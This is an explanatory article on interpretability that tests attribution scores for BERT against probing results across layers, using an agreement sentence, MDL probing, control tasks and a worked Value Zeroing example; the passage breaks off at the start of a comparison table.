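# Testing attribution scores against probing results across the layers of a neural network

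## The question and the tools needed to ask it

An attribution method scores the parts of an input, or of a neural network, by how much each contributes to a result. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property of the input from the network's internal states. Both belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Attribution methods are hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct scores, so researchers have compared them with other measurements, including probing results. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, a researcher can measure how well a probe performs and how much credit an attribution method gives to the word that matters, then calculate how closely the two sets of measurements agree across layers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al.,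 2023) used this comparison as part of its case for Value Zeroing, an attribution method it introduced.

### One missing verb

The comparison is easiest to follow on a single sentence. This one comes from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that differ as little as possible and of which only one is grammatical:

> The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne.

A language model has to fill the gap with "do" or "does". "Do" is correct because the subject, "pictures", is plural. The rest of the sentence doesn't determine the verb, since "not disgust Anne" fits either one and "Martha", the noun nearest to the gap, is singular and wrongly suggests "does". *Does BERT really agree?* (2022), a study of number agreement, calls a noun in Martha's position an "attractor". "Pictures" is the cue word, which is the word that determines the correct answer. The correct verb, "do", is the target,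 and the incorrect one, "does", is the foil.

Most of the experiments on sentences like this one use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it by hiding words in ordinary text and adjusting its weights until it predicted them well from the words on both sides. BERT is much smaller than current systems, but researchers have studied its grammar closely, which makes it convenient for these experiments. It gets a sentence right if it assigns a higher probability to the target than to the foil. On the agreement sentences that Mohebbi and colleagues selected, it did so 96% of the time without extra training. It must be using the subject's number, which only "pictures" supplies in the example.

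### Layers, positions and hidden states

BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. The network holds a vector for every position, which in BERT's standard version is a list of 768 numbers. At the start (layer 0), this vector depends only on the token and its position. Twelve layers follow, and each computes a new vector for every position. A hidden state is the vector for one position after a given layer. If every word in the example is a single token, there are 11 positions, including the full stop and the two markers that BERT adds at the ends. This gives 143 hidden states from layer 0 to layer 12.

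Within a layer, attention is the step that moves information between positions. From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors, by multiplying the hidden state with matrices that training has fixed. To update position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j*, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

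*zᵢ* = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ vⱼ*, where *αᵢⱼ* = softmaxⱼ (*qᵢ · kⱼ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and softmax converts any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. A large weight from the masked position to "pictures" means that the value vector of "pictures" enters the mixture at nearly full size. Each layer of BERT does this twelve times in parallel, in units called attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as reading from other positions and writing to the current one. The models in the primer read only from the current position and earlier ones, whereas BERT reads in both directions. After attention, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, without moving information between positions.

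Neither step overwrites what was there before. A residual connection adds the incoming vector to the output of the step, so that earlier content carries forward. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, simplified and without the rescaling that accompanies each step, a layer that receives the hidden state *h* computes

*h′* = *h* + attention(*h*), and then *h″* = *h′* + feed-forward(*h′*).

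A hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and everything the attention and feed-forward steps have added up to that layer. Information that reached the masked position at layer 4 may therefore still be there at layer 9, even though layers 5 to 9 added none of it.

At layer 0 the vector at the masked position is the same whether the subject is "picture" or "pictures". Only attention can bring the subject's number to that position. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, traced this process in BERT with sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy". They found a small set of directions along which the hidden states of singular and plural subjects separate, moved hidden states to the opposite side, and checked whether BERT then chose the wrong verb. Where the subject was the only word that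 revealed its number, changing the hidden state at the subject's position alone brought accuracy close to zero at layers 0 to 6 but had no effect at layers 10 to 12. When they instead found the directions at the masked position and made the change there, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%, so by the last layer BERT relies on the number encoded at the masked position.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) places the transfer from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, and finds that most of the information travels indirectly, through other tokens. Hao and Linzen's results suggest a later transfer, at around layer 9, for sentences with a single cue. The two studies used different sentences (Wikipedia text in one, a fixed template in the other) and altered the hidden states differently, so the exact layers are probably less reliable than the general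 route. In the example, that route would start at "pictures", pass in part through neighbours such as "of" or "Martha", and end at the masked position.

### Three kinds of tool

Probes show what can be read from a hidden state. To build one, a researcher runs BERT on a large set of agreement sentences, saves the hidden state at the masked position after, say, layer 4, and labels each state singular or plural according to the cue word. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state's 768 numbers, keeping BERT's weights fixed. If the classifier also predicts well on new sentences, grammatical number is decodable at that layer. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a layer profile, with one value per layer. Layer 0 serves as a baseline because the masked position has not yet received any information from its neighbours. The values can be plain accuracies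 or more refined measures that also account for how hard the label was to learn.

Attribution methods estimate how much each token contributes to a model's computation. Many were developed to answer a question that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) phrases as "Why did my model make this particular decision?" Ferrando and colleagues group the methods by the kind of evidence they use. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. Perturbation methods delete or disturb a token and record how far the output moves. Context mixing methods estimate how much each token adds to the hidden states of the others within the layers. The comparison with probing uses the share of the total score at each layer that falls on "pictures". This share is the cue alignment, and its values across the layers form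 a profile to compare with the probe's.

Activation patching tests what changes the output. Suppose a researcher runs BERT on the example and then on "The picture of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where "does" is correct. She saves one hidden state from the singular sentence, puts it in place of its counterpart in the plural sentence, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If BERT's preference shifts from "do" towards "does", the later layers used something that differs between the two hidden states. Barez and colleagues define the size of the effect as the difference in some measure of the output, such as the gap between the two verbs' scores, with and without the replacement. The substitute usually comes from an altered input, though some researchers use zeros or an average instead. Hao and Linzen's experiment is similar, but it edits the hidden state along chosen directions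 instead of replacing it completely. Their results suggest that a swap at "pictures" should change the verb if made in an early layer and have almost no effect if made in one of the last layers. The drawback of patching is that each location tested needs its own run through the network.

### Why attribution needs an outside reference

Engineers did not design BERT's way of handling agreement, so there is no design to compare an attribution score with. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, developers design the training process, but the network learns its capabilities during training, and developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Mohebbi and colleagues list among the limitations of their own evaluation that there is "no gold standard of what happens inside a model".

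The lack would matter less if the methods agreed. Mohebbi and colleagues compared the scores of several methods on a version of BERT further trained on agreement, using a sentence much like the example, "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus". Value Zeroing mainly highlighted "pictures". The gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", the attractor, and the scores derived from attention tended to highlight the marker that BERT puts at the start of every input. By the rules of grammar, "pictures" is the word that ought to matter, but a network can reach the right answer without following those rules.

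Deleting the word is a better check. When Mohebbi and colleagues replaced "pictures" with a token for an unknown word, the probability of the correct verb dropped by 0.99. That is strong evidence that BERT relied on the word in this sentence. But the test covers the whole network, so it doesn't show which of the twelve layers moved the information about grammatical number to the gap. An attribution method that claims to work layer by layer needs to be tested against a reference that also works layer by layer.

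Some earlier studies used gradient-based scores as that reference. Mohebbi and colleagues object that variants of these scores disagree considerably with one another, and using them only tests one attribution method against another. A probe is unlikely to share the particular errors of the attribution method being tested, because its labels come from the grammar of the sentences and its inputs are hidden states rather than attention weights or BERT's gradients. Activation patching would also give layer-by-layer evidence, but the 2023 comparison did not include it. The choice of reference remains unsettled. Barez and colleagues, writing three years later, list the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem in the field.

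### The test as an argument

With these pieces in place, the reasoning behind the test can be set out in steps:

1. The probe's layer profile shows at which layers the hidden state at the masked position encodes the subject's number.
2. A correct attribution method gives the cue word a high score at those layers.
3. A high rank correlation, which compares the order of the layers in the two profiles and ignores the size of the differences, shows that the profiles match.
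4. Therefore the attribution method with the highest correlation explains the network best.

This is a stronger conclusion than Mohebbi and colleagues draw from the correlation alone. They base their preference for Value Zeroing on the correlation together with two other tests, which examined whether the scores fall on the cue words at all and whether they match the effects of deleting words. Still, they take a high positive correlation as support for Value Zeroing and strongly negative correlations as a sign that gradient methods are unreliable for layer-by-layer analysis.

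Their hypothesis also assumes that the score is reliable. It predicts that if such a score aligns better with the cue word at some layer, a probe will decode number more effectively there. The test instead uses this agreement as evidence that the score is reliable. That inference can be reasonable, and much of science works this way, but its strength depends on how easily an unreliable score could have produced the same agreement.

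The list is missing the premise that the network uses the information it encodes, meaning that removing or replacing that information would change the output. Judging explanations by the probe's profile requires this premise because an explanation describes how the network arrives at "do", while the probe is trained without reference to that choice. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding spurious when a probe can extract it but the model may not rely on it for its prediction. They hold that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but that extractability does not guarantee use.

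The assumption certainly fails in one case in the example. Lasri and colleagues found that a noun's number can be decoded almost perfectly at the noun's own position in every layer of BERT, including the last. Yet BERT computes its prediction for the gap from the final hidden state at the masked position, and no attention step remains after layer 12 to carry information there from "pictures". A probe can therefore read the plural in the final hidden state of "pictures", even though it cannot influence the verb. Probing at the masked position, as Mohebbi and colleagues did, avoids this extreme case, because a hidden state there can still affect the answer at every layer. But a probe cannot establish whether the part of the hidden state it reads does affect the answer.

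## What it means for information to be encoded at a layer

The argument for testing attribution against probing starts from the claim that a probe's layer profile shows where the hidden state at the masked position encodes the subject's number. "Encodes" can mean three things here. The information may be present in the hidden state, which mutual information measures. It may be easy to extract, which probing performance measures. Or it may be newly added at that layer, which the gain measures. These measures can point to different layers of the same network, so the claim "BERT encodes number at layer 9" is incomplete without naming the measure.

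### Presence

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label *T* and a hidden state *R*,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the average number of bits it takes to state the label, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average number that someone who knows the hidden state still needs. If half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural, *H*(*T*) is one bit. At layer 0, the vector at the position of "pictures" holds that whole bit, while the vector at the masked position holds none of it yet.

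The data processing inequality limits how this quantity can change. For any function *c*, *I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)), so processing *R* can lose information about *T* but can't add any. Each layer of BERT gets all its information about the sentence from the previous layer's hidden states. The 11 hidden states after layer 9, taken together, therefore can't hold more information about the input than the 11 after layer 8.

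The vector at the masked position after layer 9 depends on all 11 vectors after layer 8, so attention can bring in information that the masked position lacked. The information about number at that position can therefore rise from zero to one bit, even though the total for the whole layer never rises.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different sentences or positions. This is a mild assumption because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so a coincidence has practically zero probability if one ignores rounding. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the whole sentence from even one token's vector, which means that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. If probing means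 estimating mutual information, the answer is therefore known in advance, and Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in these vectors "nonsensical".

Later work strengthens the case for the assumption in decoder-only transformers, which read from left to right. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies their mapping from prompts to hidden states and gives a method, with a proof, for recovering the exact prompt without any training. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the conditions for this mapping to be one-to-one all hold for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 decoder-only model, and the remaining difficulty is recovering the prompt efficiently. The counting argument still applies to BERT, which these results don't cover.

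In the example, softmax gives every token a positive weight, so changing "picture" to "pictures" alters the vector at the masked position at least slightly as early as layer 1. In exact arithmetic, that difference is enough to tell whether the noun is singular or plural. The profile for presence would be zero at layer 0 and one bit at every layer from 1 to 12, so it would not single out layer 9.

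### Ease of extraction

Real probes don't produce that profile, because they can't exploit arbitrarily small differences. A probe *q* that needs *H_q*(*T* | *R*) bits per label on average gives only a lower bound:

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H_q*(*T* | *R*)

Pimentel and colleagues infer that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Their own experiments show that even a strong probe can underestimate the information. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT in 11 languages, and compared the results with those from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors must in theory hold at least as much information as the word alone, yet BERT beat fastText in only five languages and was 0.13 bits behind in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the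 theoretically impossible results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Their probes were partly measuring how hard the information was to learn, and they end the paper by urging researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information to account for the learner's limits, measuring how much an agent can learn about the label from limited data. This version of mutual information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, so a later layer can score higher than an earlier one even when it contains no information that the earlier one lacks.

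Another approach limits the type of classifier. *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) interprets probing accuracy using the theory of usable information, or V-information. *V* is a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and usable information is how much the best classifier in the family can reduce uncertainty.

Suppose that two of the numbers in a hidden state have the same sign when the subject is plural and opposite signs when it is singular. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold, may do no better than chance. If the feed-forward network in the next layer computes the product of the two numbers, a linear probe there gets every sentence right. Mutual information is one bit at both layers, but the information usable by a linear probe rises from zero to one bit. A probe with a hidden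 layer could compute the sign of the product at the earlier layer, so the information usable by that probe would not change. Usable information therefore depends on both the hidden state and the family of probes, and a claim about what is encoded at "layer 9" needs to specify the family.

### Measuring ease in bits

Accuracy is a crude measure of ease, since two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the cost of learning as well. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, that Bob has only the hidden states, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The minimum description length, or MDL, is the length of her message. In the variant called online coding, the procedure runs as follows:

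1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random starting weights, the training procedure and the points at which to cut the data into blocks. Voita and Titov put the first cut at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the share each time, so that the last block is the second half of the data.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without any help from a probe. With *K* possible labels, each one costs log₂ *K* bits.
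3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. They started from the same weights and followed the same procedure, so their probes are identical and Alice doesn't have to send hers.
4. Alice uses the probe to send the next block. A label to which the probe assigns probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is 0.15 bits if the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gave it only 0.1.
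5. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last step until Bob has every label.

With cuts after *t*₁, *t*₂, … labels and *pᵢ* for the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* of them, the total is

MDL = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | their hidden states)

A hidden state from which a probe learns quickly gives a short message, because the probe is already useful in the early blocks. To compare datasets of different sizes, researchers divide the cost of blind guessing by this total:

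compression = *N* log₂ *K* / MDL

For 2,138 sentences, each labeled singular or plural, sending the labels without a probe takes 2,138 × log₂ 2 = 2,138 bits. A compression of 2.45 means that the message took 2,138 / 2.45 ≈ 873 bits, or about 0.41 bits per sentence. With the cuts above, Alice would send the first two labels without a probe and the last 1,069 with a probe trained on the first 1,069. A compression of 1 means that the hidden states did not shorten the message, as one would expect at the masked position at layer 0.

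Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two context-sensitive layers above its word vectors. For parts of speech, layer 1 reached 97.48% accuracy and layer 2 reached 97.31% with one random seed. With another seed the order reversed, with layer 1 at 97.38% and layer 2 at 97.48%. The message lengths stayed well apart over five seeds, at around 96,000 bits for layer 1 and 115,000 for layer 2. This stability matters when a comparison depends on the order of the layers.

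MDL also distinguished a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, the layer 1 probe's accuracy at naming the grammatical relation between two words dropped only from 94.0% to 90.3%, but the description length grew by 43%.

Compression is linked to the presence of information, because the average saving over a code based only on label frequencies cannot exceed the mutual information. But the amount of compression still depends on the probe Alice and Bob agreed on. Voita and Titov found stable results across ten settings, all of them multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. This is good evidence that the size of an MLP makes little difference, but weaker evidence about other kinds of probe.

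### Control tasks and the choice of probe

A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising the label for each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created control tasks with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

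On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP could have memorised most of what it got right. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy.

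Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one comes first. With the linear probe, Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher accuracy at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly higher selectivity at layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes there may use it instead of a representation of part of speech. In a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the best layer by selectivity varied with the probe. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, had higher selectivity at layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2), while an MLP had higher selectivity at layer 2 (1.4 against −1.0).

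MDL and selectivity are both meant to correct for a probe's ability to learn the task itself, but they can rank layers differently. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment, the same type of MLP had higher selectivity at layer 2 (7.9) than at layer 1 (5.6), but a shorter description length at layer 1. Selectivity rises when part of speech becomes clearer, but also when word identity becomes fainter, so its changes across layers mix the two. Pimentel and colleagues make the related objection that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. MDL therefore seems the safer choice for ranking layers.

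*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem with control tasks. Its method probes a language model with prompts instead of a separate classifier, and other tests had indicated that the method had little capacity to learn a task by itself. But it scored 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. Hidden states that make words easy to recognise do help, so a high control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

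The random labels must also match the shortcut that a probe might take. In the agreement test, every probe reads the same token, the mask, so assigning a random tag to each input word would not help. A probe is more likely to rely on the identity of the subject. "Pictures" is always plural, so a probe that identifies this noun from the hidden state at the masked position can get the number right without any general representation of number. A suitable control would assign random labels to subject nouns. Using different subject nouns in the training and test sentences would also help.

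*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea in a similar way. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. To test for this, one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis outperformed the shuffled control, so their performance did not come from position alone.

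The choice of probe still affects layer profiles in recent models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (also known as *Echoes of BERT*), Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. They predicted a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural) from the hidden state at the word's own position. For inflection, linear probes and MLPs scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer in most languages. Random forests, which average the decisions of many decision trees, scored between 0.65 and 0.90 on the same hidden states and did worse in later layers.

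For lemmas, by contrast, linear accuracy started high and fell with depth, from 0.9 to 0.3 in the steepest case among the English models. Li and Subramani conclude that lexical information becomes increasingly nonlinear in later layers, but their results conflict. They report in one place that MLPs beat linear probes on lemmas, and in another that linear probes consistently beat MLPs, by 0.2 to 0.5. Because there were thousands of lemmas, they ran random forests only on inflection, so those results can't resolve the conflict. The flat profile for inflection across layers is better supported, and it gives no reason to single out one layer as the place where inflection is encoded.

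### What a layer adds

Because of the residual connections, a high score at one layer may be left over from an earlier one. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore distinguish global measures, which compare a layer with layer 0, from local ones, which compare it with the layer just before. With Acc(*ℓ*) for a probe's accuracy at layer *ℓ*, the basic versions are

global: Acc(*ℓ*) − Acc(0)  
local: Acc(*ℓ*) − Acc(*ℓ* − 1)

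The local measure is the gain. It can miss changes in the information a layer encodes, because a layer that adds some information while making an equal amount unreadable has a gain of zero. To account for this, Kunz and Kuhlmann also trained probes on the concatenated hidden states of both layers and subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on the earlier layer alone. The two versions gave similar results.

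Kunz and Kuhlmann applied the measures to seven BERT models, each for a different language. One task was to predict the position of a word's parent, the word it depends on grammatically, and another was to predict the position of its grandparent. Global scores peaked on average at layer 6.1 for parents and 6.7 for grandparents, but the largest gains came at around layer 2 for both. With the joined version, the first three layers accounted for 67% of the sum of all positive gains for parents and 61% for grandparents.

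The choice of measure reversed the order of two tasks. Researchers had expected BERT to identify a word's part of speech in deeper layers when it is not the word's most common one. The global results matched this expectation, with average peaks at layer 6.1 for these unusual cases and 3.6 for ordinary ones. By the joined local measure, the unusual cases came earlier, at 1.3 against 2.1. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the most helpful features are surprisingly shallow, since the biggest improvement tends to come as soon as a probe has access to any context.

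The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. The first three layers' share for parents ranged from 27% in the Hebrew model to 79% in the Czech one, and the models differ in their training data as well as their language. Residual connections are another difficulty, as Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge. If information became hard to read at one layer and easy again at the next, it would count as a gain at the later layer even though it was already in the network. We also can't tell from a gain whether attention brought the information from another position or the feed-forward network made it easier to read, which matters for deciding whether gains are the right comparison for context mixing scores.

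### Reducing a profile to one layer

Researchers often summarise a whole profile with a single layer number. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) made the practice popular with its finding that BERT handles parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference in that order. Part of its evidence came from mixing weights. Instead of probing each layer separately, this method gives one probe a weighted sum of all the layers,

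*m* = Σ*ℓ* *s*(*ℓ*) *h*(*ℓ*)

and learns the weights *s*(*ℓ*) along with the probe. A large weight then counts as a sign that the layer holds much of the relevant information.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, showed why mixing weights can mislead. The mix is a sum of each layer's vector multiplied by its weight, so the size of the weight depends on the vector's length, or norm. If the vectors at one layer are a tenth as long as those at another, the layer needs ten times the weight to contribute the same amount. In XLNet, a 2019 model related to BERT, the vectors at layer 0 are far shorter than the rest. Toshniwal and colleagues had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on this layer for coreference, which means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Fayyaz and colleagues argue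 that the large weight was compensating for the short vectors. BERT's norms are much more even, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that small differences could still affect the results. Rescaling the vectors before mixing them reduces the problem.

Probing each layer separately avoids it, and Fayyaz and colleagues did so with MDL. Their results for BERT on naming the grammatical relation between two words, with the gains worked out from them, are:

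| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 5.99 | 8.39 | 9.49 | 10.75 | 12.75 | 13.57 | 14.45 | 14.95 | 15.25 | 14.34 | 13.17 | 12.08 | 11.06 |
| Gain | – | 2.40 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.09 | −1.02 |

The information is easiest to extract at layer 8, but the largest gain is at layer 1, and layer 8 itself adds very little. To summarise such a profile, Fayyaz and colleagues used the centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by the compression *c*(*ℓ*) at each layer:

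centre of gravity = Σ*ℓ* *ℓ* · *c*(*ℓ*) / Σ*ℓ* *c*(*ℓ*)

For the figures in the table, this gives about 6.5. The expected layer is the corresponding average weighted by the gains, and it is about 3.4 if only positive gains are counted. The same 13 measurements therefore give layer 8, 1, 6.5 or 3.4, depending on the summary used.

The centre of gravity also tends strongly towards the middle layers. A flat profile over layers 0 to 12 would have a centre of 6, and BERT's pronounced rise and fall shifts it by only half a layer. If we first subtract the compression at layer 0 from every value, to count only the improvement over the bare word vectors, BERT's centre moves to about 7.0.

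## What an attribution score at a layer measures

The other profile in the comparison comes from an attribution method, and what it measures depends on the method. Mohebbi and colleagues tested ten methods alongside random scores. Seven give context mixing scores, which estimate how much the hidden state of token *j* contributes to the new hidden state of token *i* within a single layer. The other three give output-directed scores, which estimate how much a hidden state at a given layer affects the final answer. In the example, *i* is the masked position, *j* is "pictures", and the final answer is BERT's score for "do".

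A word's context mixing score and output-directed score can differ completely. At layer 12, "pictures" can still have a high context mixing score, but its output-directed score is exactly zero because its final hidden state no longer affects the verb.

### From attention weights to vector norms

The simplest context mixing score is the attention weight *αᵢⱼ*, averaged over the heads. It leaves out the value vector that the weight multiplies. If "pictures" has a weight of 0.3 and a long value vector, it can change the masked position more than a token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector close to zero.

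Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, scored token *j* by the length of its weighted vector, ‖*αᵢⱼ f*(*hⱼ*)‖, where *αᵢⱼ* is the attention weight and *f*(*hⱼ*) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. For a whole layer, they add the token's weighted vectors from all the heads before taking the norm.

This correction explained why earlier work had found that many BERT heads put large weights on the separator, a marker added at the end of a text, yet changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. On 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the norm of its transformed vector. Where the weight was large, the vector tended to be short, so little information reached the other tokens. They also found that BERT reduces the influence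 of common words through the norm, not the weight. The norm had a correlation of 0.75 with a word's frequency rank, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors, while the weight's correlation was only 0.06.

### Adding the rest of the layer

A BERT layer applies layer normalisation after each of its two residual connections, once before the feed-forward network and once after it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each number with learned factors.

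*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the norm-based score to the first residual connection and the first normalisation. If *y* = Σⱼ *yⱼ* is the vector entering the normalisation, with one part per token, then

LN(*y*) = Σⱼ *g*(*yⱼ*) + *β*, where *g*(*yⱼ*) = *γ* ⊙ (*yⱼ* − mean(*yⱼ*)) / *s*(*y*)

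Here *s*(*y*) is the standard deviation of the whole vector, *γ* and *β* are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The split is exact because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and every part is divided by the same *s*(*y*). The residual connection adds *hᵢ* to the part that belongs to token *i*. Each token's score is again the norm of its part.

Including the residual connection greatly reduces the measured relative contribution of other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated a mixing ratio, which compares the combined contribution of all other tokens with that of the token itself. In BERT, the ratio averaged 97.1% when computed from attention weights and 85.2% when computed from norms. It fell to 22.3% when the calculation included the residual connection, and to 18.8% when it also included normalisation. By this measure, each layer mostly preserves what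 was already at a position.

Mohebbi and colleagues object that the vector in the residual connection is not purely the token's own, because earlier layers have already mixed context into it. This is a fair objection to reading the ratio as the amount of context in a hidden state, but the ratio still indicates how much a single layer adds. The choice directly affects cue alignment, since any credit given to the masked position's own earlier state reduces the share left for "pictures".

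A norm also ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, but both get a high score. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed ALTI, which measures how close each token's part *tᵢⱼ* lies to the complete output *yᵢ* of the first half of the layer:

*dᵢⱼ* = ‖*yᵢ* − *tᵢⱼ*‖₁

*cᵢⱼ* = max(0, ‖*yᵢ*‖₁ − *dᵢⱼ*) / Σₖ max(0, ‖*yᵢ*‖₁ − *dᵢₖ*)

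The subscript 1 stands for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. ALTI uses it because a few dimensions of BERT's vectors have extremely large values, which would dominate the ordinary norm because it squares them. A token whose part points directly against the output gets a score of zero.

GlobEnc, from Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), extends the 2021 score to include the second residual connection and the second normalisation. It leaves out the feed-forward network's direct effect because the output of that network's nonlinear function doesn't split into one part per token. The feed-forward network affects the score only through the standard deviation in the second normalisation.

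Covering more of the layer doesn't always bring a score closer to a given reference. On a sentiment task, Modarressi and colleagues combined the scores of all layers and compared them with a gradient-based score. When the scores included the first residual connection, the average correlation was 0.73. Adding only the first normalisation lowered it to −0.21, and including both normalisations raised it to 0.77. The reference was itself an attribution score, but the figures still show how much stopping halfway through a layer can affect the scores. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) later extended the norm-based approach to the feed-forward network.

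### Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing avoids splitting the layer's output into parts. It changes one input to the mixing step and runs the rest of the layer again. To measure how much token *j* contributes to token *i*:

1. Run the layer normally and save the new hidden state *h̃ᵢ*.
2. Set the value vector of token *j* to zero in every head, keeping all queries and keys, and therefore all attention weights, as they were.
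3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including both residual connections, both normalisations and the feed-forward network. This gives an alternative hidden state *h̃ᵢ*⁻ʲ.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two:

*Cᵢⱼ* = 1 − (*h̃ᵢ*⁻ʲ · *h̃ᵢ*) / (‖*h̃ᵢ*⁻ʲ‖ ‖*h̃ᵢ*‖)

Mohebbi and colleagues repeat this for every *j* and divide each result by their sum, so the scores for the masked position add up to one. The cue alignment is then the score of "pictures".

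A toy layer shows the arithmetic. It has one head, hidden states of two numbers, and no normalisation or feed-forward network. The masked position starts at (1.2, 0) and attends to three positions:

| Position | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pictures" | 0.3 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.2) |
| separator | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| masked position | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |

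Adding the three weighted vectors to the starting state gives (1.6, 1.2), a vector of length 2. Setting the value vector of "pictures" to zero gives (1.6, 0) instead. The cosine of the angle between these two results is 1.6 × 1.6 / (2 × 1.6) = 0.8, so the distance is 0.2. Zeroing the separator's value vector gives (1.3, 1.2) and a distance of about 0.005, and zeroing the masked position's own gives (1.5, 1.2) and a distance of about 0.0005. Dividing each distance by their sum gives "pictures" 97% of the total.

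The other context mixing scores give quite different shares for the same layer:

| Score | Parts of a BERT layer it leaves out | Share of "pictures" in the toy layer |
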